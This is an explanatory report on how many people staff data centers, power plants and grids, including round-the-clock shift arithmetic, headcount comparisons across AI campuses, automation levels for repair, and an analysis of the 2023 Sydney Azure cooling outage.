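# How many people run data centers, power plants and grids, and how much of the work is automated

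## What keeps a data center and its power supply running

A data center is a building, or a campus of several, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use data centers to train AI models and run them for users. The newest sites are very large. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) describes campuses of millions of square feet that need hundreds of megawatts of power or even a gigawatt, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

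Data centers employ few people for their size. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose figure Goldman and Rapp repeat, puts a typical data center at fewer than 200 local jobs. That total doesn't show which of those workers a data center could run without for an hour, a week or a year. Every data center also depends on power plants and a grid that have their own crews.

### From the power plant to the server

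Most power plants make electricity by spinning a turbine with steam, hot gas, water or wind. Transformers at the plant raise the voltage so that less energy turns to heat in the transmission lines, which carry the power across the country. The lines and the plants and customers they connect make up the grid. Operators in control rooms keep production equal to consumption from second to second, because the wires store almost no energy. Transformers at a substation near the data center lower the voltage again.

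MEP Academy's *How data center electrical systems work* gives the usual order of the electrical equipment. Power arrives at 13.2 to 34.5 kilovolts and passes through switchgear (heavy switches and circuit breakers that can cut off a faulty section), transformers, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), and power distribution units, which divide it among the racks of servers. The UPS is mostly batteries. When the grid fails, it takes over at once until the diesel generators can carry the whole site. The generators need 10 to 30 seconds to start, according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. They are seldom needed, since most of the operators who spoke to the Virginia legislature's auditors for JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reported no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all of them a few hours long.

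Some data center campuses have their own power plants on site. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants could be supplying data centers by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

Servers use about 60% of a data center's electricity, and storage systems and network equipment about 5% each, according to IEA figures reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Almost all of that power ends up as heat. By 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so pumps and fans have to remove heat continuously. If they stop, the servers have to shut down, even if they still have power. IEA's *Energy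 demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of electricity use at efficient hyperscale sites (the very large ones that serve companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and over 30% at less efficient company-owned ones.

Finally, a data center needs a network to connect its servers to each other and to the outside world. Many of the cables are optical fibers that end in a transceiver, a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. Data centers use a great many transceivers, which fail often.

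### Control, upkeep and supply

Control work means watching equipment and giving it commands, for example by reading a temperature, opening a breaker, starting a pump or moving computing jobs away from a failing server. A person can do it from anywhere with a good connection. Power companies use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) to carry measurements to a control room and commands back, and the staff of one room can look after many distant plants. But a command can only move equipment that has a working motor and data link, and if a breaker jams, somebody has to go and look at it.

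Data centers and their power supplies need regular inspection, cleaning, repair and replacement of parts, all of which require a person or a robot on site. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual routine at a cloud provider. Software detects a hardware fault and issues a repair ticket that identifies the part and its location, and a technician goes to fix it. This usually takes days, or hours if the fault is urgent. For a bad network link, the technician first pulls out the transceiver, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber, then replaces them, and as a last resort replaces the switch or the server's network card.

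Supply covers what the site uses up, mainly fuel, water and spare parts. Some of it needs nobody on site, since gas can arrive by pipeline and a clerk can order parts from another continent. But diesel comes by truck, and someone has to connect the hose. Stocks keep the site running between deliveries. Google's *Explore our photo gallery* shows tanks of cooling water at the company's campus in Midlothian, Texas, kept in case the public supply fails.

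A single fault can require monitoring, repair and spare parts. For example, a generator might fail a routine test, triggering an alarm on a screen, perhaps in another state. A mechanic then finds a dead starter battery and can replace it only because somebody had stocked a spare.

Although control work can be done remotely, Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, recommends that data centers with high reliability targets keep one or two qualified operators on site at all hours. He reasons that an automated building may correct a single fault by itself, but one fault often sets off others, and an emergency can grow in the time it takes an operator to drive in.

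Van Loo was a vice president of Uptime Institute, which sells staffing assessments, so he had some interest in the answer. The company's incident database partly supports him. Redundant equipment accounted for 38% of averted incidents, while good maintenance and technicians who caught problems early together accounted for 42%. But operations were the root cause of 39% of incidents in the same database, and Van Loo's examples are human errors that come from fatigue, ignorance of the system or a skipped procedure. Hong and colleagues add that a technician who moves one cable can disturb its neighbors and cause new faults. People on site therefore both prevent and cause incidents, and these percentages don't show how a site with nobody there would have fared.

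### Why one post takes five people

A year has 365 × 24 = 8,760 hours. The average American worker put in 1,796 hours in 2024, in the OECD figures that JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) reprints. To fill one post at every hour of the year therefore takes

8,760 ÷ 1,796 ≈ 4.9 people.

The number of employees needed to staff one position around the clock depends on the country. German employees average 1,294 hours a year, which would give roughly 6.8. JILPT cautions that the data are better suited to comparisons over time than between countries.

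That average includes part-timers, so a crew of full-time shift workers can manage with slightly fewer people. Miller (2011) calculated the number from the roster in *Staffing of Regular, Cyclic 24/7 Operations*, a white paper for the US pipeline regulator. Four people who share a post equally each work 2,184 hours a year, or 42 hours a week, with no time off for holidays or illness. Allowing for 10 public holidays and 14 days each of vacation, sick leave and training raises the number needed to about 4.6, and Miller sets the minimum for a single control desk at five.

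With five people per post, if one quits, the other four are back at 42 hours a week and no one is free to cover vacations. Departures are common. In Uptime Institute's *Operators struggle to retain staff* (2024), 69% of respondents said that data-center employees had left their organization in the past year. One power plant described in CCJ's *Plant personnel turn workforce attrition into a positive* has six technicians for a single post outside the summer season. Four rotate through 12-hour shifts, each working alone, and the other two work days, cover absences and keep the procedures up to date.

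One person per shift may not be enough. Miller advises against working alone between 2 and 6 a.m., when a tired controller has nobody to take over or talk a problem through with. For data centers, Mission Critical's *Revealing the myth of single person continuous shift coverage* argues that at least two people are needed because one person can't safely switch high-power circuits, work at height or enter a confined space. Keeping two people on site at every hour takes ten shift workers. The magazine adds two coordinators, an assistant, a supervisor and a manager, for a facilities staff of fifteen, two of whom are in the building at night.

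A site also needs staff for maintenance, beyond those who keep each post filled. For each trade, Van Loo adds the hours of presence and maintenance and divides the total by the hours one person can work. Suppose a site needs an electrician present at all times, or 8,760 hours a year, and has 5,000 hours of electrical maintenance a year, of which the electrician on shift can do 3,000 between rounds. The other 2,000 hours bring the total to 10,760, which takes six electricians.

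### What a headcount leaves out

Many of the people who keep a data center running work for companies other than its operator. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them on contract, so a count of only the operator's own employees would give about 25. Contract workers can include guards and technicians. Computer Weekly's *Union claims Google datacentre contractors in US face repercussions* reports that in 2022 a union accused Google's contractors of retaliating against three workers at its data centers, two guards from the security firm Allied Universal and a data technician from the agency Modis.

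The 50 people are never all in the building at once. If they all worked on a round-the-clock roster, about ten would be there at 3 a.m. (50 ÷ 4.9). The real number is likely lower, because managers and many others work days.

Visiting repair crews are even easier to miss. A power plant does much of its upkeep during planned outages, which are scheduled shutdowns for inspection, repair or refueling, and contractors do most of that work. They are best counted in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time for a year. A hundred contractors who come for five weeks each year add up to about ten FTE. They are not on the plant's payroll, but the plant would not run for long without them. A count of people on site also leaves out operators in a distant control room, whom the plant needs just as much.

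Other counts are too high, usually because they include construction. Microsoft's *Datacenter jobs fact sheet* (2021) gives 300 to 400 jobs a year for an average data center, but this includes bricklayers and crane crews as well as the shift technicians, guards and inventory staff who stay on afterwards. JLARC credits the industry with 74,000 jobs across Virginia. George Mason University's *Data Centers* (2026) divides these into about 59,000 temporary construction jobs and about 15,000 permanent ones.

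### Three senses of "running without people"

A claim that a plant or data center "runs without people" can mean at least three things, and they are far apart.

The weakest is unattended operation, in which nobody is on site and the equipment runs until something breaks or runs out. Redundancy lengthens this period because when a pump fails, a spare starts, and the site keeps running with one fewer spare. Van Loo describes a nearly unattended data center where technicians did maintenance two or three days a week and nobody made rounds. Security guards watched the alarms and phoned for help, and the operator relied on redundant equipment to keep the site running until help came.

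Self-repair goes further, with machines finding and fixing faults without human help, using a stock of spare parts. How long this can continue depends on the stock and on the repair machines, which also wear out. Hong and colleagues anticipate this problem and don't want today's data-center technicians to become technicians for the robots.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter on the future of AI, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a group of AI systems, with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks one will more likely than not exist by 2036. Upkeep alone would require robots to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips. Growth would require mines for high-purity quartz, factories that turn it into wafers and chips, and new power plants. Her definition requires the robots to be in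 place already, so the population would not count as self-sufficient if AI systems could in principle run a power plant but humans still did the repairs.

Cotra calls this a late milestone. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she suggests weaker milestones that may matter more for policy, such as how many humans it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and whether those humans need expertise or could just follow an AI's directions. A site with 50 workers might need the expertise of all 50, or only their physical labor.

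### Microsoft Research's levels of automation

Hong and colleagues at Microsoft Research offer a scale for the middle sense, self-repair, which they adapted from the levels that car engineers use for self-driving. The examples below are about repairing a network link, except the last, which covers the whole building.

| Level | Who does the repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Technicians do everything by hand | A technician pulls out a transceiver and pushes it back in |
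| 1, operator assistance | Technicians operate machines that help them | A technician plugs a dirty transceiver into a unit that inspects and cleans it |
| 2, partial automation | Machines do particular tasks while a person supervises or steers from a distance | A robot arm carries the transceiver to the cleaning unit and back while a person watches |
| 3, high automation | Machines do whole tasks from start to finish with limited supervision | Arm and cleaning unit restore the link by themselves, and a person steps in only if they fail |
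| 4, full automation | Machines do every repair in the data center without supervision | Robots also replace servers and lay new fiber, in halls that no technician enters |

In 2024 Hong and colleagues placed their own prototypes between Levels 2 and 3 and called a fully self-maintaining data center "many years away". They also expected Levels 3 and 4 to come more easily once Level 2 works, but gave no measurements to support this. One reason to doubt it is that each higher level must handle rarer and more varied faults, and they already name the variety of parts as one of their largest difficulties.

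At Level 4, people can still oversee the work from elsewhere on the grounds, but designers can pack the halls too tightly for a human to work in. Level 4 covers only repairs, so a data center could reach it while a driver still delivered the diesel and a crew still changed the filters at a nearby power plant.

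## How many people work at a hyperscale campus

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana. It is one of the few AI sites with public figures for both its workforce and its IT power, the power its computers draw. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts the finished campus at about 1,000 permanent jobs and 5 gigawatts of IT power. That is about 20 people per 100 megawatts (MW).

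Both numbers are plans, and Meta expects to have 1,000 permanent workers only when both phases are running, by 2036, according to KPEL, a local radio station. The first plan was for 4 million square feet, $10 billion and at least 500 jobs, according to Louisiana Economic Development. The expansion raised the investment fivefold and the floor area to nearly 10 million square feet, but only doubled the jobs.

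A tax agreement gives Meta a reason to keep at least part of the promise. KPEL reports that the company can get a 60% cut in property tax on the second phase by 2032 if it creates 300 permanent jobs, and an 80% cut once it reaches 500. The jobs must pay at least 150% of the state's average salary, or roughly $93,000. Guards and cleaners seldom earn that much, and even data center technicians have a median salary of about $88,000, according to Glassdoor data cited in Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee*. So the jobs that qualify Meta for the tax cut may not be the same as the "more than 1,000 roles" that Meta (2026) promises, which could include contractors.

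### Campuses with half the numbers

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, is already running. *Meta Prometheus* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the campus has 471 MW of IT power now and will have 1,022 MW by 2028. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment. It gives no headcount.

A headcount for Prometheus would be hard even to define. Some of the servers are in weatherproof tents, some in conventional buildings, and others in colocation facilities, where a landlord leases out the space and runs the power and cooling. The campus also has its own gas-fired power plants. A full count would have to include Meta's employees, the landlords' employees, the power plant crews and everyone's contractors.

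Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus has cost about $17.8 billion so far, or $38 million per megawatt. At that price, Hyperion's 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, nearly four times the $50 billion Meta has committed. Either the $50 billion leaves out most of the chips or Meta will have to spend far more later. In both cases, jobs per billion dollars is a poor way to compare campuses.

Oracle, by contrast, gives a headcount but no power figure. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, claims that the company's AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people each "as operations begin, grow, and evolve over time". Josh Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, and he wrote the post to win over communities near the sites. He expects the company to hire nearly 8,000 people in Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. He names five campuses in those states, so the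 average is about 1,600 people each if there are no others. At Hyperion's ratio, 1,600 people would look after 8 gigawatts. One of the five, the Stargate campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, is already operating. A count of the people who work there today would be much better evidence than a forecast, but Pitcock gives only the number of construction workers to date, more than 8,000.

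The backers of a planned A$32 billion campus in Queensland also promise a high number of direct operational jobs, 1,400, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The AI company Anthropic would be the main tenant.

### Virginia has ten times as many people per megawatt

JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, estimated that employees and contractors held over 8,000 full-time jobs at the state's data centers in the 2023 fiscal year. It counted about 340 buildings, which draw about 5,050 MW, so there are roughly 160 workers per 100 MW.

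That power includes cooling and electrical losses, which Hyperion's 5 gigawatts leaves out. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that data centers draw on average 1.52 times as much power as their computers use, and that recent buildings routinely draw 1.3 times as much or less. At those ratios, Virginia has roughly 200 to 240 people per 100 MW of IT power, at least ten times as many as Meta plans for Hyperion.

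| Site | Permanent jobs | Power | Investment | People per 100 MW of IT power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | about 1,000 | 5,000 MW (IT) | over $50 billion | 20 | Under construction, full staff by 2036 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | no figure | 471 MW (IT) | $17.8 billion | unknown | Running, still growing |
| Five Oracle campuses | nearly 8,000 | no figure | no figure | unknown | Abilene running, others to follow |
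| Western Downs, Queensland | 1,400 | no figure | A$32 billion | unknown | Planned |
| All of Virginia | over 8,000 | 5,050 MW (total) | no comparable figure | 200 to 240 | Running in 2023–24 |

Dividing by floor area removes most of the gap. Virginia has 63 million square feet of data centers, or one worker for every 7,900 square feet. Hyperion would have one for every 10,000. The two differ much more in how much computing fits into the space, since Hyperion would have about 500 watts of IT power per square foot, compared with 50 to 60 in Virginia.

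Differences in power per rack explain much of this. According to Donnellan and colleagues, racks still most commonly draw 4 to 5 kilowatts, but some facilities now have racks that draw more than 100. Servers drawing 100 MW in total would fill 20,000 racks at 5 kilowatts each, but only 1,000 at 100 kilowatts each.

Whether 1,000 people are enough for Hyperion therefore depends on which tasks take up most of their time. Guarding, cleaning and inspection rounds grow mostly with the size of the buildings, and relative to building size, Meta plans only slightly fewer workers than Virginia's data centers employ. Repairs depend more on the number of chips, cables and pumps that can fail. If repairs take up most of the technicians' time, either the planned workforce seems too small or Meta expects each technician to do far more work.

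The choice of ratio matters a great deal. Prometheus would need about 95 people at Hyperion's ratio and more than 900 at Virginia's.

### Who the workers are

Operators list the roles at a data center more readily than the number of people in each. This table combines the roles that JLARC and Pitcock describe with those in *How Many Jobs Does a Data Center Create?* (Jones, 2026), an article from a company that sells recruiting software.

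| Role | Work | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Replace failed parts, install servers and run cables | The operator, or the tenant in a colocation building |
| Facilities engineers and technicians | Watch and maintain the power and cooling equipment | The operator |
| Electricians and pipefitters | Repair and replace switchgear, pumps and pipes | Contractors who often work at the site full time |
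| Network specialists | Connect new capacity as it opens | Often visitors who move between sites |
| Guards | Control who gets in and patrol the site | Contractors |
| Logistics workers | Receive shipments, order parts and keep stock | Varies (Oracle includes them in its workforce) |
| Cleaners and gardeners | Look after the halls and grounds | Contractors |

Electrical and cooling work continues after the construction crews leave. According to JLARC, a data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that break down over time, and operators also rearrange these systems when they replace the computers.

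### Why the estimates conflict

George Mason University calls employment the "single most misused data-center statistic". Construction jobs are one reason, but counts of permanent workers conflict too.

Industry representatives told JLARC that a 250,000-square-foot building has 50 workers, or one per 5,000 square feet. At that rate, all of Virginia's data centers would employ 12,600 people, about 50% more than JLARC's statewide estimate. That estimate implies about 32 workers in a building of the same size. Companies built more than a quarter of the space in 2022 and 2023, so some halls may not have been full yet, which would explain part of the gap.

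The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives a newer count of 9,395 jobs in fiscal year 2025, up from 7,955 in 2024. Operators supplied these numbers, and the state did not check them. Part of the rise may be because 62 companies reported, compared with 56 the year before. The 2024 total is slightly lower than JLARC's estimate for 2023, although the industry was growing. About a tenth of the industry doesn't use the tax exemption, and some operators may have left out contractors.

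The US Chamber of Commerce's model gives 157 permanent local jobs per data center, about three times JLARC's 50. Jones explains that the 157 include jobs in the supply chain, such as those at the diesel supplier and the landscaping firm. JLARC's 50 include contractors only if they work at the site full time. The Queensland campus's backers count 1,400 direct jobs, but this figure isn't comparable with either of the others because they put cleaners, gardeners and some maintenance workers in a separate group of 2,100 indirect jobs.

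Pitcock's "more than a thousand" differs from JLARC's figure mainly in that it covers a whole campus over years of growth, while JLARC's covers one building in full operation. Goldman and Rapp found that AI campuses are never really "finished", because companies build them in phases over decades and refit the older halls. Electricians who spend years on such refits could count as either construction workers or permanent staff.

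Rules of thumb based on money don't predict staffing any better. An analysis by Data Centre Geeks, which Information Age cites, estimates one permanent job for every $33 million invested in a large, efficient AI data center. It predicts about 700 jobs at the Queensland campus, half of what the backers promise, and about 1,500 at Hyperion, 50% more than Meta promises. Information Age attributes Meta's lower number partly to automation, but its evidence is that Meta has tested robots on routine maintenance, which doesn't show that robots affected the staffing plan.

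### From posts to headcount

Suppose a hyperscale campus has 100 MW of IT power. The staffing numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic, and a real operator might well choose half or twice as many people.

Eight people are on duty at all hours: two operators who watch the power and cooling, three technicians who repair servers, and three guards who cover the gate, the cameras and the patrol. Each post takes five employees to staff around the clock, so the eight posts take 40. Another 34 people work only on weekdays.

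| Group | Round-the-clock posts | Weekday jobs | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling operators | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Server and network technicians | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Guards | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Electricians and pipefitters | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Logistics workers | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Managers and clerks | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cleaners and gardeners | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 34 | 74 |

On a weekday there are up to 42 people on the campus. At 3 a.m. there are eight, only five of whom can make repairs. A data center in Sydney had three people on its night shift when it failed in 2023.

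The headcount for this campus depends on who is included. It has 10 operators per 100 MW if an operator is someone who runs the power and cooling, and 35 if server technicians count as well. If the guards, cleaners, gardeners, electricians and pipefitters all work for contractors, the company has 45 employees of its own. The total of 74 leaves out the diesel delivery driver and the visiting generator mechanic.

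Shift length changes the result too. Five people per post is enough when shifts fit neatly into a day, as two of 12 hours or three of 8 do. But about seven in ten operators schedule shifts of 8 to 10 hours, according to Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025). If all the shifts last 10 hours, it takes three to cover a day, with six hours of overlap. One post then needs

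3 × 10 × 365 = 10,950 hours a year,

or about 6.1 people at the American average of 1,796 hours. With six people per post instead of five, the campus would need eight more workers. The overlap isn't wasted if the crews use it for maintenance.

Suppose the campus grows to 500 MW and needs five times as many operators, technicians, electricians and pipefitters, but only twice as many guards, managers and other staff. The headcount rises to 277, or 55 per 100 MW. Even if the second group didn't grow, the 43 technical workers per 100 MW would still be more than twice Hyperion's whole planned workforce per 100 MW. To get down to 20 per 100 MW, each technical worker would have to look after more than twice as much power, or some workers would have to be left out of the count.

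### Two studies that look beyond single sites

In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright use federal employment data by county from 2003 to 2024, rather than company headcounts, and a list of about 1,500 American data centers. They compare places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it, using 52 canceled projects. Companies tend to build in places that are already growing, so a simple comparison with other counties would count jobs that would have come anyway.

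After a county's first large data center opened, employment rose over a decade by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. In a typical county, this comes to about 100 to 200 jobs, depending on the type of data center. Wages didn't change. Hyperscale sites raised employment in both industries, while colocation sites raised it only in data processing. Bahar and Wright think this is because a hyperscale campus needs high-capacity fiber connections and network operations centers nearby, whereas a colocation landlord's tenants may have no local staff.

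The comparison is well designed, but 52 canceled projects are a small group to stand in for what would have happened anyway, and Bahar and Wright have already revised their results once. Federal statistics sort workers by their employer's industry, so a guard from a security firm doesn't appear under data processing. The data also end before the largest AI campuses opened. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, which says that no donation influenced the findings.)

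Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, finds in *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026) that colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale companies. This and the previous result can both be true because the largest hyperscale campuses are much bigger. Revelio Labs puts a typical colocation campus at about 100,000 square feet and the largest hyperscale ones at over 2.5 million, 25 times as much. With a tenth as many people per square foot, a hyperscale campus of that size would still employ two and a half times as many people in total.

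Revelio Labs' figures for individual roles are less useful here because they describe whole companies. Engineers make up almost 60% of the workforce at hyperscale companies, but many of them write software far from any data center. Sales and customer support staff who work on site make up 11% of employees at colocation companies and 0.8% at hyperscale ones. Colocation companies' employee counts also leave out the technicians whom tenants send to look after the tenants' servers.

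The company's forecast is much too high. The company expects the roughly 700 data centers under construction in the United States to bring 700,000 to 2.5 million on-site jobs, or 1,000 to 3,600 each. Even the low end is as many people per data center as Meta plans for all of Hyperion. Virginia, Georgia and Ohio together have fewer than 20,000 permanent data center jobs, according to Virginia's tax report and the state figures that Jones collects.

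### Not enough electricians

Operators are finding it harder to fill jobs. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. Some had also lost staff, 28% to competitors and 10% to other industries. Donnellan and colleagues blame fast growth, the retirement of experienced staff and too few newcomers.

The shortage of electrical skills has grown faster than the others, with 25% of operators reporting it in 2023 and 38% in 2026. In 2026, 38% also reported a shortage of junior and mid-level operations staff, and 34% reported a shortage of mechanical skills. These percentages are shares of organizations, so they don't show how many jobs are vacant. Most respondents work at conventional sites, and 76% have no rack that draws 30 kilowatts or more. Donnellan and colleagues argue that AI campuses make the shortage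 worse because they need more staff and new skills, but the survey doesn't measure their effect separately.

In Uptime Institute's 2025 staffing survey, 57% of operators named junior and mid-level operations among the jobs with the highest turnover. According to Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), colocation companies had higher turnover than companies that run data centers for their own use, even though they offered shorter shifts and more mentoring, so better conditions may not be enough to keep junior staff. In the staffing survey, 55% of operators had increased their spending on salaries over the past year.

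Companies have started to train their own workers. Oracle trains technicians inside working data centers, starting in Abilene. Meta is spending $115 million on a free program for electricians, welders, plumbers and fiber technicians in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas, with a guaranteed job at the end. But Axios reports that graduates will go to Meta's general contractors on construction sites, so the program may speed up building more than it helps staff the finished campuses, which need many of the same trades.

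## The 2023 Sydney outage: three people on a night shift

On the evening of 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a Microsoft data center in Sydney, and the voltage on the grid dipped. The dip shut down cooling equipment, and two halls of servers for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, overheated. Customers such as Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar lost service completely.

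Microsoft blamed the size of the night crew in a preliminary review published three days later, but mostly withdrew that explanation in its final review on 21 September.

### From the lightning strike to the last database

The two halls shared seven chillers, machines that cool the water pumped through a building. The halls needed at least four; five were running and two were on standby. The dip stopped all five, and only one of the standby chillers started. Chillers elsewhere on the campus stopped too. Some restarted automatically, but 13 across the campus, including these five, stayed off until someone could restart them by hand.

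Most of the times below come from Microsoft's reviews, which Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) and the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics quote at length. The time the technicians reached the roof is less certain because it comes from a vendor's blog post, DiskMFR's *3 Engineers Fight Server Crisis*.

| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:41, 30 August | The voltage dips |
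| 18:43 | Five chillers fail to restart |
| about 19:40 | Technicians reach the chillers on the roof |
| 20:30 | Monitoring software detects failing storage and databases |
| 21:15 | Repeated attempts to restart the last five chillers have failed |
| 21:34 | Staff decide to shut down the equipment in both halls |
| 22:12 | The chillers run again |
| 23:30 | Temperatures in the halls are back to normal |
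| 01:10, 31 August | All equipment has power again |
| 08:40 | Most services are back |
| 06:00, 4 September | The last services recover |

Press reports usually put the outage at 46 hours, the time from the dip to 4:40 p.m. on 1 September, the end time given in Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*. The cooling problem lasted less than five hours. Repairing the damage that the heat and the sudden shutdown had done to storage and databases took the rest of the time.

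Technicians had to do some of that work by hand because diagnostic software couldn't examine storage machines that were switched off. They pulled out components and put them back one at a time to find the ones that kept a machine from starting, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out*. They replaced several components, then had to put some of the faulty originals back temporarily to recover all the data.

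Other recovery work could be done remotely but still required people. A group of machines that held more than 250,000 databases failed, and Microsoft had no well-tested tool for moving databases out of a failed group, so engineers moved them with scripts they ran by hand. Meanwhile, an automated system approved outdated requests and marked some healthy machines as unhealthy, which slowed the recovery further.

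The outage affected AEMO, which operates Australia's electricity market and grid. AEMO declared a major incident because some of its applications ran on Azure, according to the timeline in Global-Roam's *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023). Global-Roam, whose own electricity-market software also went down, doesn't report any effect on the power supply.

### Why the chillers did not restart

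A chiller needs water moving through it before it can run, so its starting sequence includes signaling a pump to switch on. In Sydney, the pumps for the five chillers never got that signal. Microsoft didn't know why when it wrote the preliminary review, and it asked the manufacturer to investigate.

Meanwhile, the servers kept running and heating the water. A safety mechanism blocks a chiller from starting when the water is above a certain temperature, because water that warm could damage it. By the time the technicians reached the last five chillers, the water had passed that limit. Someone could have made up for the missing signal earlier by starting these chillers by hand, but now nobody on the roof could get them running.

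The only remaining option was to shut down the equipment producing the heat. Some of it had already shut itself down, and at 21:34 the staff began switching off the rest remotely. This cooled the water, and the chillers were running 38 minutes later.

The two spare chillers were little help because they protect against separate breakdowns, and a voltage dip hits every machine at once. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, missed this in Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023) when he rated the chance of five signals failing together during a dip as "extremely, extremely low" and asked whether an attacker might have caused it. The odds are that low only if the failures are independent. Microsoft later traced the dip to lightning.

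John Booth, a data-center consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that the design was to blame. He thinks the dip should have started the backup generators, which would have kept the cooling on. That may not have been enough, since a voltage dip is usually over before a generator can start, and the chillers could already have tripped. Batteries for the chillers, or controls that tolerate a short dip, would deal with the problem more directly.

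### A procedure written for a smaller failure

The technicians followed Microsoft's written emergency procedure for restarting chillers. They went up to the roof and restarted the chillers in sequence, moving from one data center to the next. This would work for one or two failed chillers, but Microsoft conceded that it was too slow for 13 spread over a large campus.

It also put the chillers in the wrong order. The technicians had to restart eight others before reaching the five that served the two hottest halls. Those halls needed four working chillers and had one, so restarting three more should have been enough to save them. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data-center operations in the Asia-Pacific region, said afterwards that the crew should have started with the buildings that had the most heat to remove.

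A crew that reached these five chillers earlier would probably have restarted them. According to the final review, the other eight were restarted by hand, and so were these five once the water had cooled. This makes it unlikely that a larger crew would only have reached the same result faster because the chillers themselves were faulty, as iTnews concluded from the preliminary review.

The number of people needed depends on how many restarts are urgent (*n*), how many minutes each one takes, including the walk (*t*), and how many minutes remain before the water is too warm (*T*):

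people needed = *n* × *t* ÷ *T*, rounded up.

Microsoft hasn't published how long a restart takes (*t*) or how long the water stays cool enough (*T*), so suppose they are 15 and 60 minutes. If all 13 chillers are equally urgent, the campus needs 13 × 15 ÷ 60 = 3.25 people, which rounds up to four, so a crew of three is too small. If only three chillers are urgent and the crew knows which, one person can restart them in 45 minutes.

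### Four more technicians or better software

After the outage, Microsoft raised the night team from three technicians to seven, rewrote the procedure so that crews restart the chillers with the highest heat load first, and updated the control system so that the chillers would restart automatically.

Only the software update removes the need for people, and only for this fault. Microsoft always called the larger team a temporary precaution until the new software was in place. Hughes said that "you never want to deploy humans to fix problems" that software can fix. Microsoft also concluded that three technicians would have been enough with the new restart order. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since technicians cost money. Adding four people to a 12-hour night shift all year takes 17,520 hours of work, or about ten employees working average American hours. But the arithmetic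 of the restarts supports Microsoft's conclusion.

The figure of three also needs correcting, because it included only the staff who could reset chillers. According to Hughes, other operations staff were on site, some of them in the operations center. This slightly weakens the case for small crews, because even with these extra people there, apparently none of them could help reset the chillers.

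The chillers had an automatic restart before the lightning strike, but it failed in a way nobody had foreseen. Better software fixes that fault, but the next unforeseen failure will again need someone who can climb to the roof. Without anyone on site, the Sydney data center would probably have lost more than two halls, since all 13 chillers would have stayed off. Automatic and remote shutdowns could have protected most of the servers, but the servers would have stayed off until somebody arrived.

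### The same failure in Singapore's region and in Europe

Another Azure site had lost its cooling the same way less than seven months before Sydney did. In February 2023 a power surge stopped every chiller at a data center in the Southeast Asia region, and Microsoft shut down servers there too, according to the notice preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft Azure* (2023).

A similar incident occurred in the West Europe region on 5 and 6 November 2025, more than two years after Sydney's, according to Microsoft's *Azure Incident Retrospective*. W.Media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* reports that there was a power sag, all the cooling units went offline, and safety mechanisms automatically shut the servers down as temperatures rose. Microsoft's notice lists the overheating as the cause of the sag, but presumably the sag caused the overheating. The cause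 may have differed from Sydney's, so the incident doesn't prove that the software fix failed, but it does show that fixing one campus leaves others exposed.

Amazon also had to shut down an overheating data center in northern Virginia. Engineers moved customers' traffic to other sites, which can keep a service running, but some of the hardware stayed down until the company could bring more cooling online, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*.

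### Staffing for an ordinary night and for a bad one

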